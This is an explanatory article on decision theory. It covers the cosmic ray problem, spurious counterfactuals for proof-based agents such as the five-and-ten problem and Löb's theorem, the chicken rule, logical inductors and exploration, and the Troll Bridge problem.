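# The cosmic ray problem and spurious counterfactuals in decision theory

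## The cosmic ray problem and how to calculate it

The cosmic ray problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among actions. An agent may take either $1 or $100. It is almost certain to take the $1, so if it took the $100, the most likely explanation would be a malfunction. Malfunctions are expensive, so it takes the $1. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) posed the problem as an objection to evidential decision theory, one of the two standard theories of rational choice. The agent undervalues taking the $100, and this error persists only because it keeps the agent from taking the $100. Such an error is called a spurious counterfactual. Agents that choose by searching for proofs can make a related error.

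### Three ways to value an action

Under each of these decision theories, an agent should take the action with the highest expected utility (the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability). The theories differ on how the agent should imagine taking each action while it is still deciding.

To evaluate an action, an agent using evidential decision theory (EDT) updates on "I take this action" as it would on any other news, and calculates the utility it then expects. It chooses the action with the highest conditional expected utility, which is the action that would be the best news about the world.

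Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent imagines changing its action and the action's effects, while holding fixed everything the action does not cause. This gives a counterfactual expectation, the utility to expect if the agent were to take the action. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in which this differs from the conditional expectation. Suppose a rational agent can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill. Someone who learned that it picked up the $1 would guess that it had a good reason, perhaps that a strange man nearby pays $1,000 for $1 bills. But if the agent had simply taken the $1 instead of the $100, it would be $99 poorer.

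Functional decision theory (FDT), their own proposal, treats an agent's decision as the output of a mathematical function. To evaluate an option, an FDT agent imagines that output changing, along with everything that depends on it, including copies of the agent and accurate predictions of it. FDT and CDT recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it predicted that the agent would leave behind a visible $1,000. The CDT agent takes both the box and the $1,000, since the contents of the box are already settled. The FDT agent leaves the $1,000, because the prediction depends on the same function as the choice. The EDT agent also leaves it, because doing so is evidence that the box contains $1,000,000.

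For decades the standard example against EDT was the smoking lesion, an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. The EDT agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that it will get cancer, and it gains nothing by abstaining. Yudkowsky and Soares think the example is confused because it requires an agent that does not know its own desires. Also, if every EDT agent abstains, there is no correlation between smoking and cancer among EDT agents. They wanted a case that raised the same issue without leaving EDT this defense.

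### The problem

Suppose an agent is certain it will take $1 when it could have $100. To calculate the conditional expectation of taking the $100, it must divide by the probability that it does so, which is zero, so the expectation is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares define EDT so that the agent ignores actions of probability zero, which leaves this agent with only the $1. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn made the general point in 1977 that extreme enough beliefs about its own choice can lead an EDT agent to take any action, whatever else it knows.

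Defenders of EDT usually answer that an agent is never completely certain of its future actions. A cosmic ray might strike its brain and make it take the $100. Every action then has some positive probability, so conditioning on an action never requires dividing by zero.

In the cosmic ray problem, an agent chooses between $1 and $100. With a vanishingly small probability, a cosmic ray makes it do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done. If the agent learns that this has happened, it must go to hospital for a check-up that costs $1,000. An EDT agent that almost always takes the $1 will reason that if it takes the $100, a ray must have struck. It therefore expects a net loss of $900 from taking the $100, so it takes the $1.

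### The calculation

Yudkowsky and Soares make the argument in words. What follows is a calculation from the stakes they set.

Let p be the probability of a ray, and let q be the agent's prior probability that it intends to take the $100. Assume that rays strike without regard to what the agent intends. There are two ways for it to end up with the $100. It may have intended the $1 and met a ray, which has probability p(1−q), or it may have intended the $100 and met no ray, which has probability (1−p)q. The probability of a ray, given that the agent takes the $100, is the share of the total that belongs to the malfunction:

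P(ray | takes $100) = p(1−q) / [p(1−q) + (1−p)q]

By the same reasoning,

P(ray | takes $1) = pq / [pq + (1−p)(1−q)]

The conditional expectation of each action is the money in hand minus $1,000 times the matching probability. With p at one in a million, the results are these:

| q, prior of intending $100 | P(ray given $100) | Value of taking $100 | Value of taking $1 | EDT agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
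| 0 | 1 | −$900 | $1 | $1 |
| 10^-6 | 0.5 | −$400 | about $1 | $1 |
| 10^-5 | about 0.09 | about $9 | about $1 | $100 |
| 10^-3 | about 0.001 | about $99 | about $1 | $100 |
| 1 | 0 | $100 | −$999 | $100 |

The agent's choice changes when the $100 minus the expected hospital bill equals $1. This happens when the probability of a ray given the $100 is 0.099, or odds of 99 to 901. For small p and q, the odds of a ray given the $100 are close to p/q, so the agent refuses the $100 whenever q is below about 9p, which is about nine in a million here.

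On either side of that line, the agent's belief about itself comes true. An agent with q at zero intends to take the $1 every time. About once in a million rounds, it ends up with the $100 because of a ray and pays for the check-up, as it expected. An agent with q near one intends to take the $100 and gets it, and would rightly suspect a ray if it ever got the $1. If an agent revises q after seeing which action its own calculations favour, q moves to zero from below the line and to one from above it.

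An agent that intends to take the $1 averages slightly less than $1 per round, and one that intends to take the $100 averages slightly less than $100. The first agent has accurate beliefs and computes correctly from them, but it earns about $99 less per round than the second.

The link between the $100 and the ray lasts only as long as the agent's policy does. Diffractor, commenting on a similar case under the LessWrong post *Dutch-Booking CDT*, pointed out that a side bet big enough to make the feared action optimal also stops that action from being a sign of a ray.

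### Why CDT and FDT agents take the $100

The ray comes before the act, and the act does not cause it. A CDT agent that imagines taking the $100 therefore leaves the probability of a ray at p, regardless of its record. The expected cost of the check-up is 1,000p, a tenth of a cent, under either action, so taking the $100 is better by $99. The FDT agent imagines its decision function returning "$100" and makes the same choice, since rays do not depend on what that function returns.

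To contrast the agents, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone warning each one that, by pure statistical happenstance, it takes the $100 only when a cosmic ray has hit it. CDT and FDT agents ignore the warning and take the money, which makes the warning false, while the EDT agent heeds it and leaves the money, which keeps it true. In their view, EDT goes wrong because an agent imagining an action assumes that every correlation between that action and the world still holds, including correlations that no mechanism would preserve if the agent chose differently.

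### Would a sensible agent ever hold such a belief?

A defender of EDT can object that the trap depends on an absurd prior, and this objection has considerable force. When p is one in a million, an agent that assigns even a 1 in 100,000 chance to intending to take the $100 will take it. An agent that starts with an open mind calculates that taking the $100 has a much higher expected value, and so grows more confident that it will take it. A long record of taking $1 cannot easily explain the prior either, because an agent that had always reasoned this way could have built up that record only if it was in the trap from the start.

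The trap is narrow, however, only because of these particular numbers. If the check-up costs C dollars, the critical value of q is roughly p times (C − 99)/99. When C is below $99 there is no trap, because taking the $100 is better even if a ray is certain. When C is $1,000,000 and p is still one in a million, the agent refuses the $100 at any q below about 1 percent. If the check-up costs $1,000 but p is one in a hundred, the agent refuses at any q below about 9 percent. An agent might ordinarily have that much doubt about any action it has so far judged to be a mistake.

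It also matters that the belief is true. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that an EDT agent can object to the smoking lesion problem, because the problem gives it false beliefs about agents like itself. The agent in the cosmic ray problem can't make that objection. A defender of EDT who calls this agent's prior unreasonable needs a standard other than accuracy, and the formula for EDT doesn't contain one. As Yudkowsky and Soares note, the formula takes the agent's starting beliefs as given and leaves open how the agent should arrive at consistent beliefs about its own actions.

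Philosophers have proposed additions to EDT that bear on this problem. Ellery Eells's "tickle defence" holds that an agent that notices its own inclinations already knows whatever its act could have revealed about them, so the act gives it no new evidence. This works well in the smoking lesion problem, but it makes things worse here, because an agent that introspects and finds a settled intention to take the $1 has just set q to zero, the top row of the table. Richard Jeffrey's ratification test asks the agent to choose an act that still looks best on the supposition that it has decided on it. Both acts pass, so the test does not settle which one to take. Given a decision for the $1, following through is worth $1 and ending up with the $100 is worth −$900. Given a decision for the $100, following through is worth $100 and ending up with the $1 is worth −$999.

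Yudkowsky and Soares raise a further objection to EDT using a related case, the XOR blackmail. An honest predictor sends the agent a letter asking for $1,000, but only if either the house has no termites and the agent will pay, or the house has termites, a $1,000,000 loss, and the agent will not pay. Once the letter has arrived, paying proves that the house has no termites, so the EDT agent pays, even though the money does nothing about termites. The agent makes this mistake unless it has an extreme prior that gives paying a probability of zero. Drawing on the philosopher James Joyce, they conclude that if EDT agents do well only when someone else has found the best action and taught them to expect it of themselves, EDT is not the correct theory of rational choice.

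That seems slightly too harsh for the cosmic ray problem, since most priors lead the agent to the $100 without any teaching. The defence establishes that EDT does not force any agent to take the $1. But EDT still endorses taking the $1 for an agent that expects to take it, and it gives that agent no reason to want to expect otherwise.

### Conditioning on the impossible

In *EDT vs CDT 2* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano took up the older difficulty of outright certainty. He had argued for EDT in an earlier post, and now acknowledged leaving out an important argument for CDT, namely that an EDT agent may have to condition on something impossible.

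A comment on his first post had already raised the objection, and Jessica Taylor (2018) quotes that comment as her starting point in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*. In her version, which has no cosmic rays, an agent in a deterministic universe knows its own source code and chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Its model of the world assigns probability one to the agent taking the $5, so conditioning on taking the $10 yields "complete garbage". If the resulting estimate for the $10 happens to be low, the agent takes the $5, which makes the model correct. Taylor observed that CDT at least produces a defined answer here, though it requires considering a world in which a physical law fails.

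She then noticed that the bad outcome is fragile. If the agent gives any positive probability to taking the $10, its conditional expectations become exactly right and it takes the $10. Her repair builds on this by having the agent consult an idealised oracle that answers questions about conditional probabilities, including probabilities about the agent itself. Taylor first considers states of belief that give every possible oracle, and so every action, a positive probability, which makes the conditionals well defined. She then allows a state in which some action has probability zero only if it is a limit of these states. The garbage equilibrium is not such a limit. She proves that in the two-bill problem, the agent takes the $10 in every remaining state.

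This answers the problem of certainty without any actual trembling of the hand, but it does not carry over to the cosmic ray problem. If p stays at one in a million and q shrinks toward zero, the conditional expectation of taking the $100 falls to −$400, then below −$800, and approaches −$900. The limit exists, but an agent that uses it takes the $1. In Taylor's example, a tiny chance of taking the better bill is enough because nothing else in the world is correlated with taking it. In the cosmic ray problem, the tiny chance consists of malfunctions, and the agent's choice depends on how q compares with p. An agent with q at one in ten million still refuses the $100, so many values of q near the bad equilibrium lead back to it.

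### Valuing the attempt

The LessWrong user shminux (2018) took a different approach in *Decisions are not about changing the world*, asking what it means in practice for a ray to make the agent do the opposite of what it would have done. On shminux's reading, the agent decides on one bill, reaches for it, ends up with the other, and realises afterwards what happened. The comparison is then between trying to take one bill and trying to take the other.

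An attempt to take the $100 succeeds with probability 1−p and otherwise yields $1 minus the $1,000 cost of the check-up, so its expected value is 100 − 1,099p. An attempt to take the $1 has an expected value of 1 − 901p. The agent should therefore attempt to take the $100 whenever p is below one half, as shminux concludes.

The cost of the check-up doesn't affect this result, because the 1,000p appears on both sides and cancels. The threshold would still be one half if hospitals were free. This shows how much the question has changed, since the cost of the check-up was the only thing that kept the EDT agent from the $100. An FDT agent would do the same sums when imagining each output of its decision function. In the post, shminux does not present them as a defence of EDT, but recommends listing possible worlds with their probabilities and utilities, and treats all three theories as needlessly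 tangled in reasoning about reasoning.

An EDT agent can still use this idea by conditioning on "I attempt to take the $100". Rays strike regardless of the attempt, so the probability of a ray stays at p for every positive q, and priors below 9p are no longer a problem. When q is exactly zero, the agent still can't condition on the attempt, because rays give a positive probability to the act but not to the attempt. Taylor's limit does help here, because the value of the attempt is 100 − 1,099p for every positive q and therefore also in the limit. With both repairs, the agent takes the $100.

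Replacing "takes" with "attempts" avoids the problem if the ray interferes between the attempt and the act. But the ray Yudkowsky and Soares introduced strikes the brain, so it could strike earlier, while the agent is forming the attempt. Then an attempt to take the $100 is itself a symptom of the ray, and the original formula applies again with "attempts" in place of "takes". A defender could consider the decision behind the attempt instead, or the reasoning behind the decision, but these are also physical events that a ray can disturb.

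A cosmic ray cannot alter the mathematical fact of which action the agent's program returns on a given input. An agent that conditioned on that fact would be following an evidential version of FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares write that some functional decision theorists hope for such a version. It requires conditional probabilities that make sense even when the condition is logically false, and Yudkowsky and Soares had no formal definition of those. A commenter under shminux's post said that if the agent instead estimates its own output with a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, its behaviour is undefined when it conditions on very rare events. The commenter compared this difficulty to the cosmic ray problem.

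## How a proof-based agent talks itself out of the better action

A fixed program returns only one output on a given input, so any other output is logically impossible. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, described an agent that reasons about such outputs with proofs instead of probabilities. For each action, the agent looks for a proof of "if I take this action, the utility is u", then takes the action with the highest u. Slepnev developed the model with Vladimir Nesov to formalize updateless decision theory (UDT), an older relative of FDT. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explain in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that part of the model's appeal is that nobody has to tell the agent where it or its copies are in the world, because a proof about the world's program has to work that out.

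The agent looks for its proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. PA consists of axioms about zero, addition, multiplication and induction, plus rules for deriving new statements. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, so a computer can check it. Programs and proofs can be coded as numbers, so a statement in PA can be about what a program returns or what PA itself can prove. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true, and the arguments below assume that PA is sound.

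### The five-and-ten problem

Proof-based agents can fail at the same choice that Taylor studied, between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write the world and the agent as two short programs, roughly as follows:

```
U():                          # the world
    if A() = 5:  return 5
    if A() = 10: return 10

A():                          # the agent
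    search all proofs up to some great length for a proof of
        "(if A() = 5 then U() = x) and (if A() = 10 then U() = y)"
        where x is greater than y
    if there is one: return 5
    otherwise:       return 10
```

Here A() is the action and U() is the utility. Each program can refer to its own source code and the other's through a programming trick called quining. The agent takes the $10 unless it finds a proof that the $5 is better. Demski and Garrabrant show that if the search is long enough, the agent always finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though taking the $10 plainly yields a utility of 10.

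The problem arises from the meaning of "if" in classical logic, where "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. When P is false, the statement is true whether or not Q is, so "if 7 is even, then 2 + 2 = 5" is a true statement of arithmetic. Likewise, if the agent takes the $5, then "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" and "if A() = 10 then U() = 10" are both true.

### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, completes the explanation of why the agent takes the $5. The theorem states that if PA proves "if P is provable, then P", then PA proves P.

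According to the theorem, PA can prove "if P is provable, then P" only when it can also prove P. This is surprising because the statement only expresses trust in PA's own proofs, so it seems PA should be able to prove it for every P.

The proof uses a self-referring sentence L, built so that L is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose L is provable. Then PA proves "if L is provable, then P", and it also proves that L is provable, so it proves P. This argument can be carried out inside PA, so PA proves "if L is provable, then P is provable". The theorem assumes that PA also proves "if P is provable, then P". Together these give "if L is provable, then P", which is equivalent to L. So PA proves L, and therefore also proves that L is provable, from which P follows.

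This loop is sometimes useful. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses DupocBot, a Prisoner's Dilemma program that reads its opponent's source code and defects unless it finds a proof, below a set length, that the opponent will cooperate. When two copies play each other, each seems to need the other to cooperate first. But Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that both find the proof and cooperate if the length limit is high enough.

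### The spurious proof

In the five-and-ten problem, the loop leads the agent to choose the worse action. The derivation here adapts the one in *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) to the program above.

1. Suppose PA proves that A() = 5.
2. A program returns only one value, so PA also proves that A() is not 10.
3. A false "if" implies anything, so PA proves "if A() = 10 then U() = 0".
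4. From the world's source code, PA proves "if A() = 5 then U() = 5".
5. The agent's search finds a proof of both together. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent returns 5.
6. So if PA proves that A() = 5, then A() = 5. PA can carry out steps 1 to 5 itself, so it proves this conditional.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that A() = 5.

Step 7 establishes what step 1 only supposed. The agent's search turns up the proof that the $10 is worth nothing, and the agent takes the $5. (Because the search has a length limit, a strict version needs a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, as DupocBot does.)

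Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Every line is valid, and the statement the agent acts on is true. The error is in the agent's design, which treats "A() = 10 implies U() = 0" as if it meant "taking the $10 would yield nothing". A sound theory proves only true statements, so it cannot prove a wrong utility for the action the agent takes. An agent using such a theory can therefore make this error only about actions it does not take.

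In *Decision Theories* (2012), the LessWrong user orthonormal considered forbidding the agent from using any proof with an intermediate step about its own output, but rejected the idea. The agent could prove a statement that appears to be only about numbers but encodes its own output, and no program can recognise every such encoding.

### Which proof the agent finds first

The program above is biased, as Demski and Garrabrant admit, because it searches only for reasons to take the $5 and takes the $10 by default. A fairer agent would look for any proof of what each action yields and then take the better action. Its choice would depend on the order of its search. If it checks short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the genuine proofs follow directly from the world's code and are very short.

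The order of the agent's search matters in step 5, because even if a proof exists, the agent may find another one first and act on that instead. Benson-Tilsen points out that the derivation requires the agent to know a good deal about its own search, in particular that if "taking the $10 yields 0" has a proof, it will find that proof before any proof that the $10 yields something else. Without a condition like this, the same argument would also prove that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

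*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) describes an agent that is given a proof and acts on it if it is valid. The program that supplies the proof searches only for a proof of one statement, that action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields at most 5. If that statement is provable, the program finds the proof, the agent takes action 1, and the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, and the agent gets 5 when it could have had 10.

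That supplier is malicious by design, but Slepnev argues that an ordinary search could go wrong by accident. Suppose the world runs a long, complicated computation before paying out the 10. The genuine proof becomes long because it has to follow the computation. The spurious proof can skip the computation and stay about as short as before, because it relies only on the agent never reaching that branch. An agent that checks short proofs first may then find the spurious one. The simple case therefore offers limited reassurance, since the genuine proof was the short one there only because the world was so easy to predict.

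### How this differs from the cosmic ray problem

In both problems, the agent refuses the better action because it assigns that action a low value, and the refusal supports the valuation. Demski and Garrabrant call the general pattern a "spurious counterfactual" and give a version of the cosmic ray problem as another instance. Soares and Fallenstein sketched a version in 2014, three years before Yudkowsky and Soares. In their 2014 version, an agent will take the best action only if cosmic rays hit it, so if it learned that it had taken that action, it would pay a large sum to have itself reset.

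The two agents value the better action quite differently. The EDT agent in the cosmic ray problem assigns it one definite, low value. That value is a correct conditional expectation applied to the wrong question, because the agent does occasionally end up with the $100, and then there really is a ray. In the five-and-ten problem, there is no round in which the proof-based agent takes the $10 and gets nothing. PA proves that taking the $10 yields 0, but it also proves that taking it yields 10, or any other value, and the agent acts on whichever result its search happens to favour.

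A cosmic ray agent takes the $100 if it starts out confident enough that it will, but a proof-based agent has no prior to adjust. Searching for longer only makes it more likely to find the bad proof.

Making the proof-based agent less certain of its situation does not necessarily help either. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent that is 95 percent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can repeat the same spurious reasoning within that 95 percent. If the added uncertainty comes from possible hardware faults, taking the $10 becomes possible again, but the agent may then expect a fault whenever it imagines taking the $10, which is the cosmic ray problem.

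### When the agent learns instead of proving

Most agents would have to learn from experience what their actions lead to, because they could not prove it. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that experience can fail to correct an agent's mistaken belief that the $10 is worthless.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains a logical inductor as a stock market in mathematical statements, whose prices improve over time. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents corresponds to a probability of 50 percent. Roughly, the market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

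To decide between the bills, the agent needs the expected utility given each action. It gets these values from conditional contracts, which *Logical Induction* (2016) describes as costing and paying roughly nothing if the condition is false. A contract on the utility of taking the $10 therefore pays out only if the agent takes the $10.

Garrabrant supposes that one trader starts with most of the money in the market. In every round, this trader bets that the $5 has its true value and that the $10 is worth less. No one else has enough money to move the prices much, so the agent takes the $5. The trader loses nothing, because the bets about the $5 were accurate and the bets about the $10 are void, and so can repeat them in the next round. A rival who knew that the $10 was worth $10 could buy contracts on it at the low price, but would only get the money back each time. Since nobody can profit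 by correcting the price, the market still meets the definition of a logical inductor.

This shows that some logical inductors fail in this way, but not how common the failure is. One commenter asked whether the rich trader was representative, and suggested adding traders who would keep the market's probability for every action above some minimum. The reply was that a conditional bet settles only if its condition comes true, so the rich trader loses no money unless the agent sometimes takes the $10, even if the market gives that action a high probability. Another comment noted that an inductor that gives proved statements probability one and respects the rules of propositional logic solves this problem, because the value of the $10 is provable. This solution doesn't cover the cases that motivated Garrabrant, in which the agent can't prove what its actions yield.

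Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, agree that maximising expected utility with a logical inductor's probabilities fails for this reason. Their own theory evaluates hypotheses that each recommend an action and promise a reward. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent expects, the agent can go on rejecting it only if it keeps testing the hypothesis by taking the recommended action, and the rewards fall far enough short of the promise. Consider the hypothesis "take the $10 and get $10". Every test would pay exactly $10, so the agent could reject the hypothesis only finitely many times. The theory gets the right answer because it requires the agent to act on the belief in question, which a void bet never does.

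### The chicken rule

For proof-based agents, Nesov found a remedy that needs no experience. He proposed it in a comment under Slepnev's 2011 post: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". It is now called the chicken rule, because the agent is said to be playing chicken with the universe. The agent first checks whether PA proves that it will not take some action. If so, it takes that action immediately. Otherwise it looks for the utility of each action and takes the best one. Slepnev gives this agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given statement has a proof, so the proof search needs no length limit.

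Suppose PA proved that taking the $10 yields 0. From the world's code, PA also proves that taking the $10 yields 10. The utility can't be both, so PA proves that the agent does not take the $10. The chicken rule then makes the agent take the $10, so PA has proved something false. If PA is sound, this can't happen, so PA proves only the genuine values and the agent takes the $10 because it is better.

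The rule breaks the earlier derivation at step 5, though the rule itself is never triggered. If PA proved that A() = 5, it would also prove that A() is not 10, and the agent would return 10. PA can therefore no longer show that a proof of "A() = 5" would make the statement true, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

The drawback is that the agent cannot know what it is going to do. If PA could prove that the agent takes the $10, PA could also prove that it does not take the $5, and the rule would make it take the $5. People outside the system can work out that the agent takes the $10 by assuming that PA is sound, which PA cannot prove about itself. Benson-Tilsen finds it unappealing for an agent to sabotage its self-knowledge this way, and notes that it is unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code.

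### What happens if the agent knows its search order

Benson-Tilsen then studied the same kind of agent without the chicken rule. The agent has a halting oracle. For each action, it goes through the possible utilities in a fixed order that it knows and stops at the first one that PA proves for that action. It then takes the action with the highest utility found.

This agent assigns each action either its true utility or the first utility on its list. If PA proves a false utility for an action, it also proves the true one, and so proves that the agent does not take that action. Every utility is then provable for the action, so the search stops at the first one it tries. The agent's choice therefore depends only on the true utilities and the ones it tries first.

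Benson-Tilsen proves exactly which action it takes. In the five-and-ten problem, with ties going to the $10, it takes the $5 when the first utility it tries for the $10 is lower than 5 and also lower than the first one it tries for the $5. Some cases:

| First utility tried for the $5 | First utility tried for the $10 | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 10 | 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 0 | $10 |
| 0 | 5 | $10 |
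| 5 | 10 | $10 |

The world is the same in every row. An agent that starts by guessing a low payoff for taking the $10 and a higher one for taking the $5 gets $5 instead of $10, even though it can determine whether any statement is provable.

To guarantee the best action whatever the true utilities are, the agent must start its search with the highest possible utility for every action. This search order has the same effect as the chicken rule. If PA proved that the agent would not take some action, the agent would credit that action with the highest utility and then take an action that PA had proved it would not take, which soundness rules out. Benson-Tilsen concludes that for agents this simple, playing chicken is the only way to guarantee the best action.

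This protection applies only when an agent reasons about itself. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* applies a search that tries the best outcomes first to a program that always outputs "Low". The options High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that the program never outputs Med, so it also proves that Med would yield 3. If the search considers Med before High, it names Med as the program's best option. The spurious value here is too high, and nothing prevents the proof because the program does not act on the search's result.

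The chicken rule is also hard to adapt to agents that use probabilities. The obvious counterpart is for the agent to immediately take any action to which it assigns probability zero. Benson-Tilsen warns that in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical statements, due to Christiano and others, this might only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal.

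## Forcing the agent to consider every action, and the Troll Bridge objection

An agent that works with probabilities has its own reasons to want something like the chicken rule. It can't calculate a conditional expectation for an action of probability zero, and it has little experience to go on for an action it almost never takes. In *Troll Bridge*, Abram Demski gets from the chicken rule to random exploration in a few small steps:

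| Rule | What it is meant to secure |
|---|---|
| If PA proves that you will not take an action, take it | PA cannot prove a refusal, so the spurious proofs fail |
| If you give an action probability zero, take it | Every action has a defined conditional expectation |
| If you give an action a probability below some small threshold, take it | The agent has some experience of every action |
| Take each action at random with some small probability | The same, with randomness from outside the agent |

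The first two rules coincide for an agent that gives probability zero to exactly the statements PA refutes. The threshold rule also covers positive probabilities below the threshold, including the infinitesimal ones that worried Benson-Tilsen. If an agent following this rule becomes too sure that it will take one action, it takes another, so it can't predict itself. Exploration has the same effect because it randomizes the agent's action.

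### What exploration repairs and what it costs

Exploration fixes the learning agent's version of the five-and-ten problem. The rich trader could keep undervaluing the $10 only because bets about it never settled. If the agent sometimes takes the $10 at random, the trader loses money each time. Garrabrant notes in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* that the agent then learns to choose the $10 in nearly all rounds.

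Exploration can also lead the agent to take the $100 in the cosmic ray problem. The random choice doesn't depend on cosmic rays, so rounds in which the agent takes the $100 at random count toward q, the probability that it intends to take the $100. The agent starts to prefer the $100 once these rounds raise q above the threshold. This requires only nine or ten such rounds per million at the original stakes, but about 1 percent of all rounds if the check-up costs $1,000,000.

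The obvious problem is that a random action may be disastrous, and an agent that makes many decisions will eventually take it. Garrabrant thinks a more serious problem is that exploring an action can have different results from choosing it. Suppose an agent gets a small reward for taking the $10 and a much larger one if a predictor expects it to take the $5. The predictor knows only what the agent knows, so it can't tell when the agent will explore. The prediction is therefore the same whichever bill the agent takes when exploring, and the $10 always looks better. The agent settles on the $10 and misses the larger reward.

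### The bridge and the proof

The Troll Bridge problem relies on this difference between choosing an action and taking it for some other reason. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow it up if and only if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. The agent can also wade through the stream, which is worse than crossing safely but better than being on the bridge when it explodes.

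In the simplest version, the troll acts if PA is inconsistent, meaning that it proves a contradiction. The world and the agent are roughly these programs, where "stay" means staying off the bridge:

```
U():                                  # the world
    if A() = cross and PA proves a contradiction: return -10
    if A() = cross:                               return 10
    otherwise:                                    return 0

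A():                                  # the agent
    if PA proves "if A() = cross then U() = 10":  return cross
    if PA proves "if A() = stay then U() = 10":   return stay
    if PA proves "if A() = cross then U() = 0":   return cross
    if PA proves "if A() = stay then U() = 0":    return stay
    otherwise:                                    return stay
```

Like Slepnev's agent, this one can determine whether PA proves any given statement. It looks for the best outcomes first, which protects it from the five-and-ten problem as the chicken rule would. PA nevertheless proves that crossing yields −10:

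1. Suppose PA proves "if A() = cross then U() = −10".
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. From the agent's code, it crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields 10 or that crossing yields 0.
4. Crossing can't yield two different utilities, so PA proves that the agent does not cross.
5. A false "if" implies anything, so PA also proves "if A() = cross then U() = 10". PA can verify that this proof exists and that the agent's first line acts on it, so PA proves that the agent does cross.
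6. PA has now proved a contradiction, so the troll blows up the bridge and the utility is −10.
7. So if PA proves "if A() = cross then U() = −10", that statement is true. PA can carry out steps 1 to 6 itself, so it proves this conditional.
8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if A() = cross then U() = −10".

PA also proves that staying yields 0. If PA is sound, it proves nothing better about crossing, so the agent stays.

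Demski's version makes the first two suppositions in the opposite order and applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses. A commenter, Stuart, pointed out that this isn't valid in general. The order above avoids the problem because step 7 no longer depends on the supposition that the agent crosses.

Stuart had earlier objected that the result seemed to depend on the agent's last line, and that an agent that crossed by default would escape. Demski first answered that the troll could also punish crossing by default. In a later reply, which Stuart agreed with, Demski worked through a more general search and found that the default didn't matter. PA easily proves that staying yields 0, so the search always ends before it reaches the last line.

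### The refusal and the reason for it

Demski doesn't object to the refusal itself. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Crossing is safe only if PA is consistent, so an agent that acts only on what PA proves can't establish that the bridge is safe. Staying off is reasonable for such an agent, even though a program that crossed without searching for proofs would get 10.

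He disputes the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up. The agent cannot tell whether PA is consistent, so it should arguably be uncertain about what would happen if it crossed. Instead it reasons as though crossing would make PA inconsistent, even though PA's consistency is a fact of arithmetic that crossing a bridge cannot change.

As in the five-and-ten problem, the statement the agent relies on is true only because the agent never crosses. But here PA does not also prove that crossing yields 10, so the agent's answer doesn't depend on which of several conflicting proofs it finds first. The chicken rule prevented conflicting proofs, but the agent still assigned the better action a wrong value.

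### An agent that can weigh the risk

An agent that uses probabilities could cross as a calculated risk. Demski considers an agent that assigns probability 1 to everything PA proves and 0 to everything PA refutes. If it assigns probability 0 to an action, it takes that action. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher conditional expectation, and stays if the two are equal. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because crossing had probability 0.

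Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10. The agent then expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so it would cross only if it had given crossing probability zero. In that case the troll blows up the bridge and the utility is −10. A proof that crossing yields −10 would therefore make the statement true, and by Löb's theorem PA proves it. The agent gives the statement probability one and stays.

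The agent refuses to cross however small the loss is, even when Demski lowers it from 10 to 0.000001. If it weighed the risk, it would cross whenever it thought the chance of crossing safely was better than about one in ten million. In the cosmic ray problem, by contrast, a cheap enough check-up doesn't deter the agent, because it still gets the $100. At the bridge, the agent is certain that crossing would bring the loss and no reward, so any loss deters it.

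One reader thought an agent that was merely confident in its logic would cross, since the expected utility is positive. Demski replied that even an uncertain agent would give the conclusion probability one as soon as it saw the proof. The agent only needs to accept the proofs it finds and eventually find this one, not know every consequence of PA. Another commenter objected that the usual form of Löb's theorem doesn't apply to what a limited search can discover. Demski agreed that the limited case needs extra assumptions, but thought Critch's work on bounded proofs could supply them.

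### Crossing safely for years, then stopping

Demski counts exploration as another dumb reason to cross, since an agent that crosses because of a coin toss is not crossing because it is a good idea. In the version of the problem with exploration, the agent faces the bridge repeatedly and explores with a small probability, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent is exploring or if PA is inconsistent. The agent therefore can't learn that the bridge holds by exploring.

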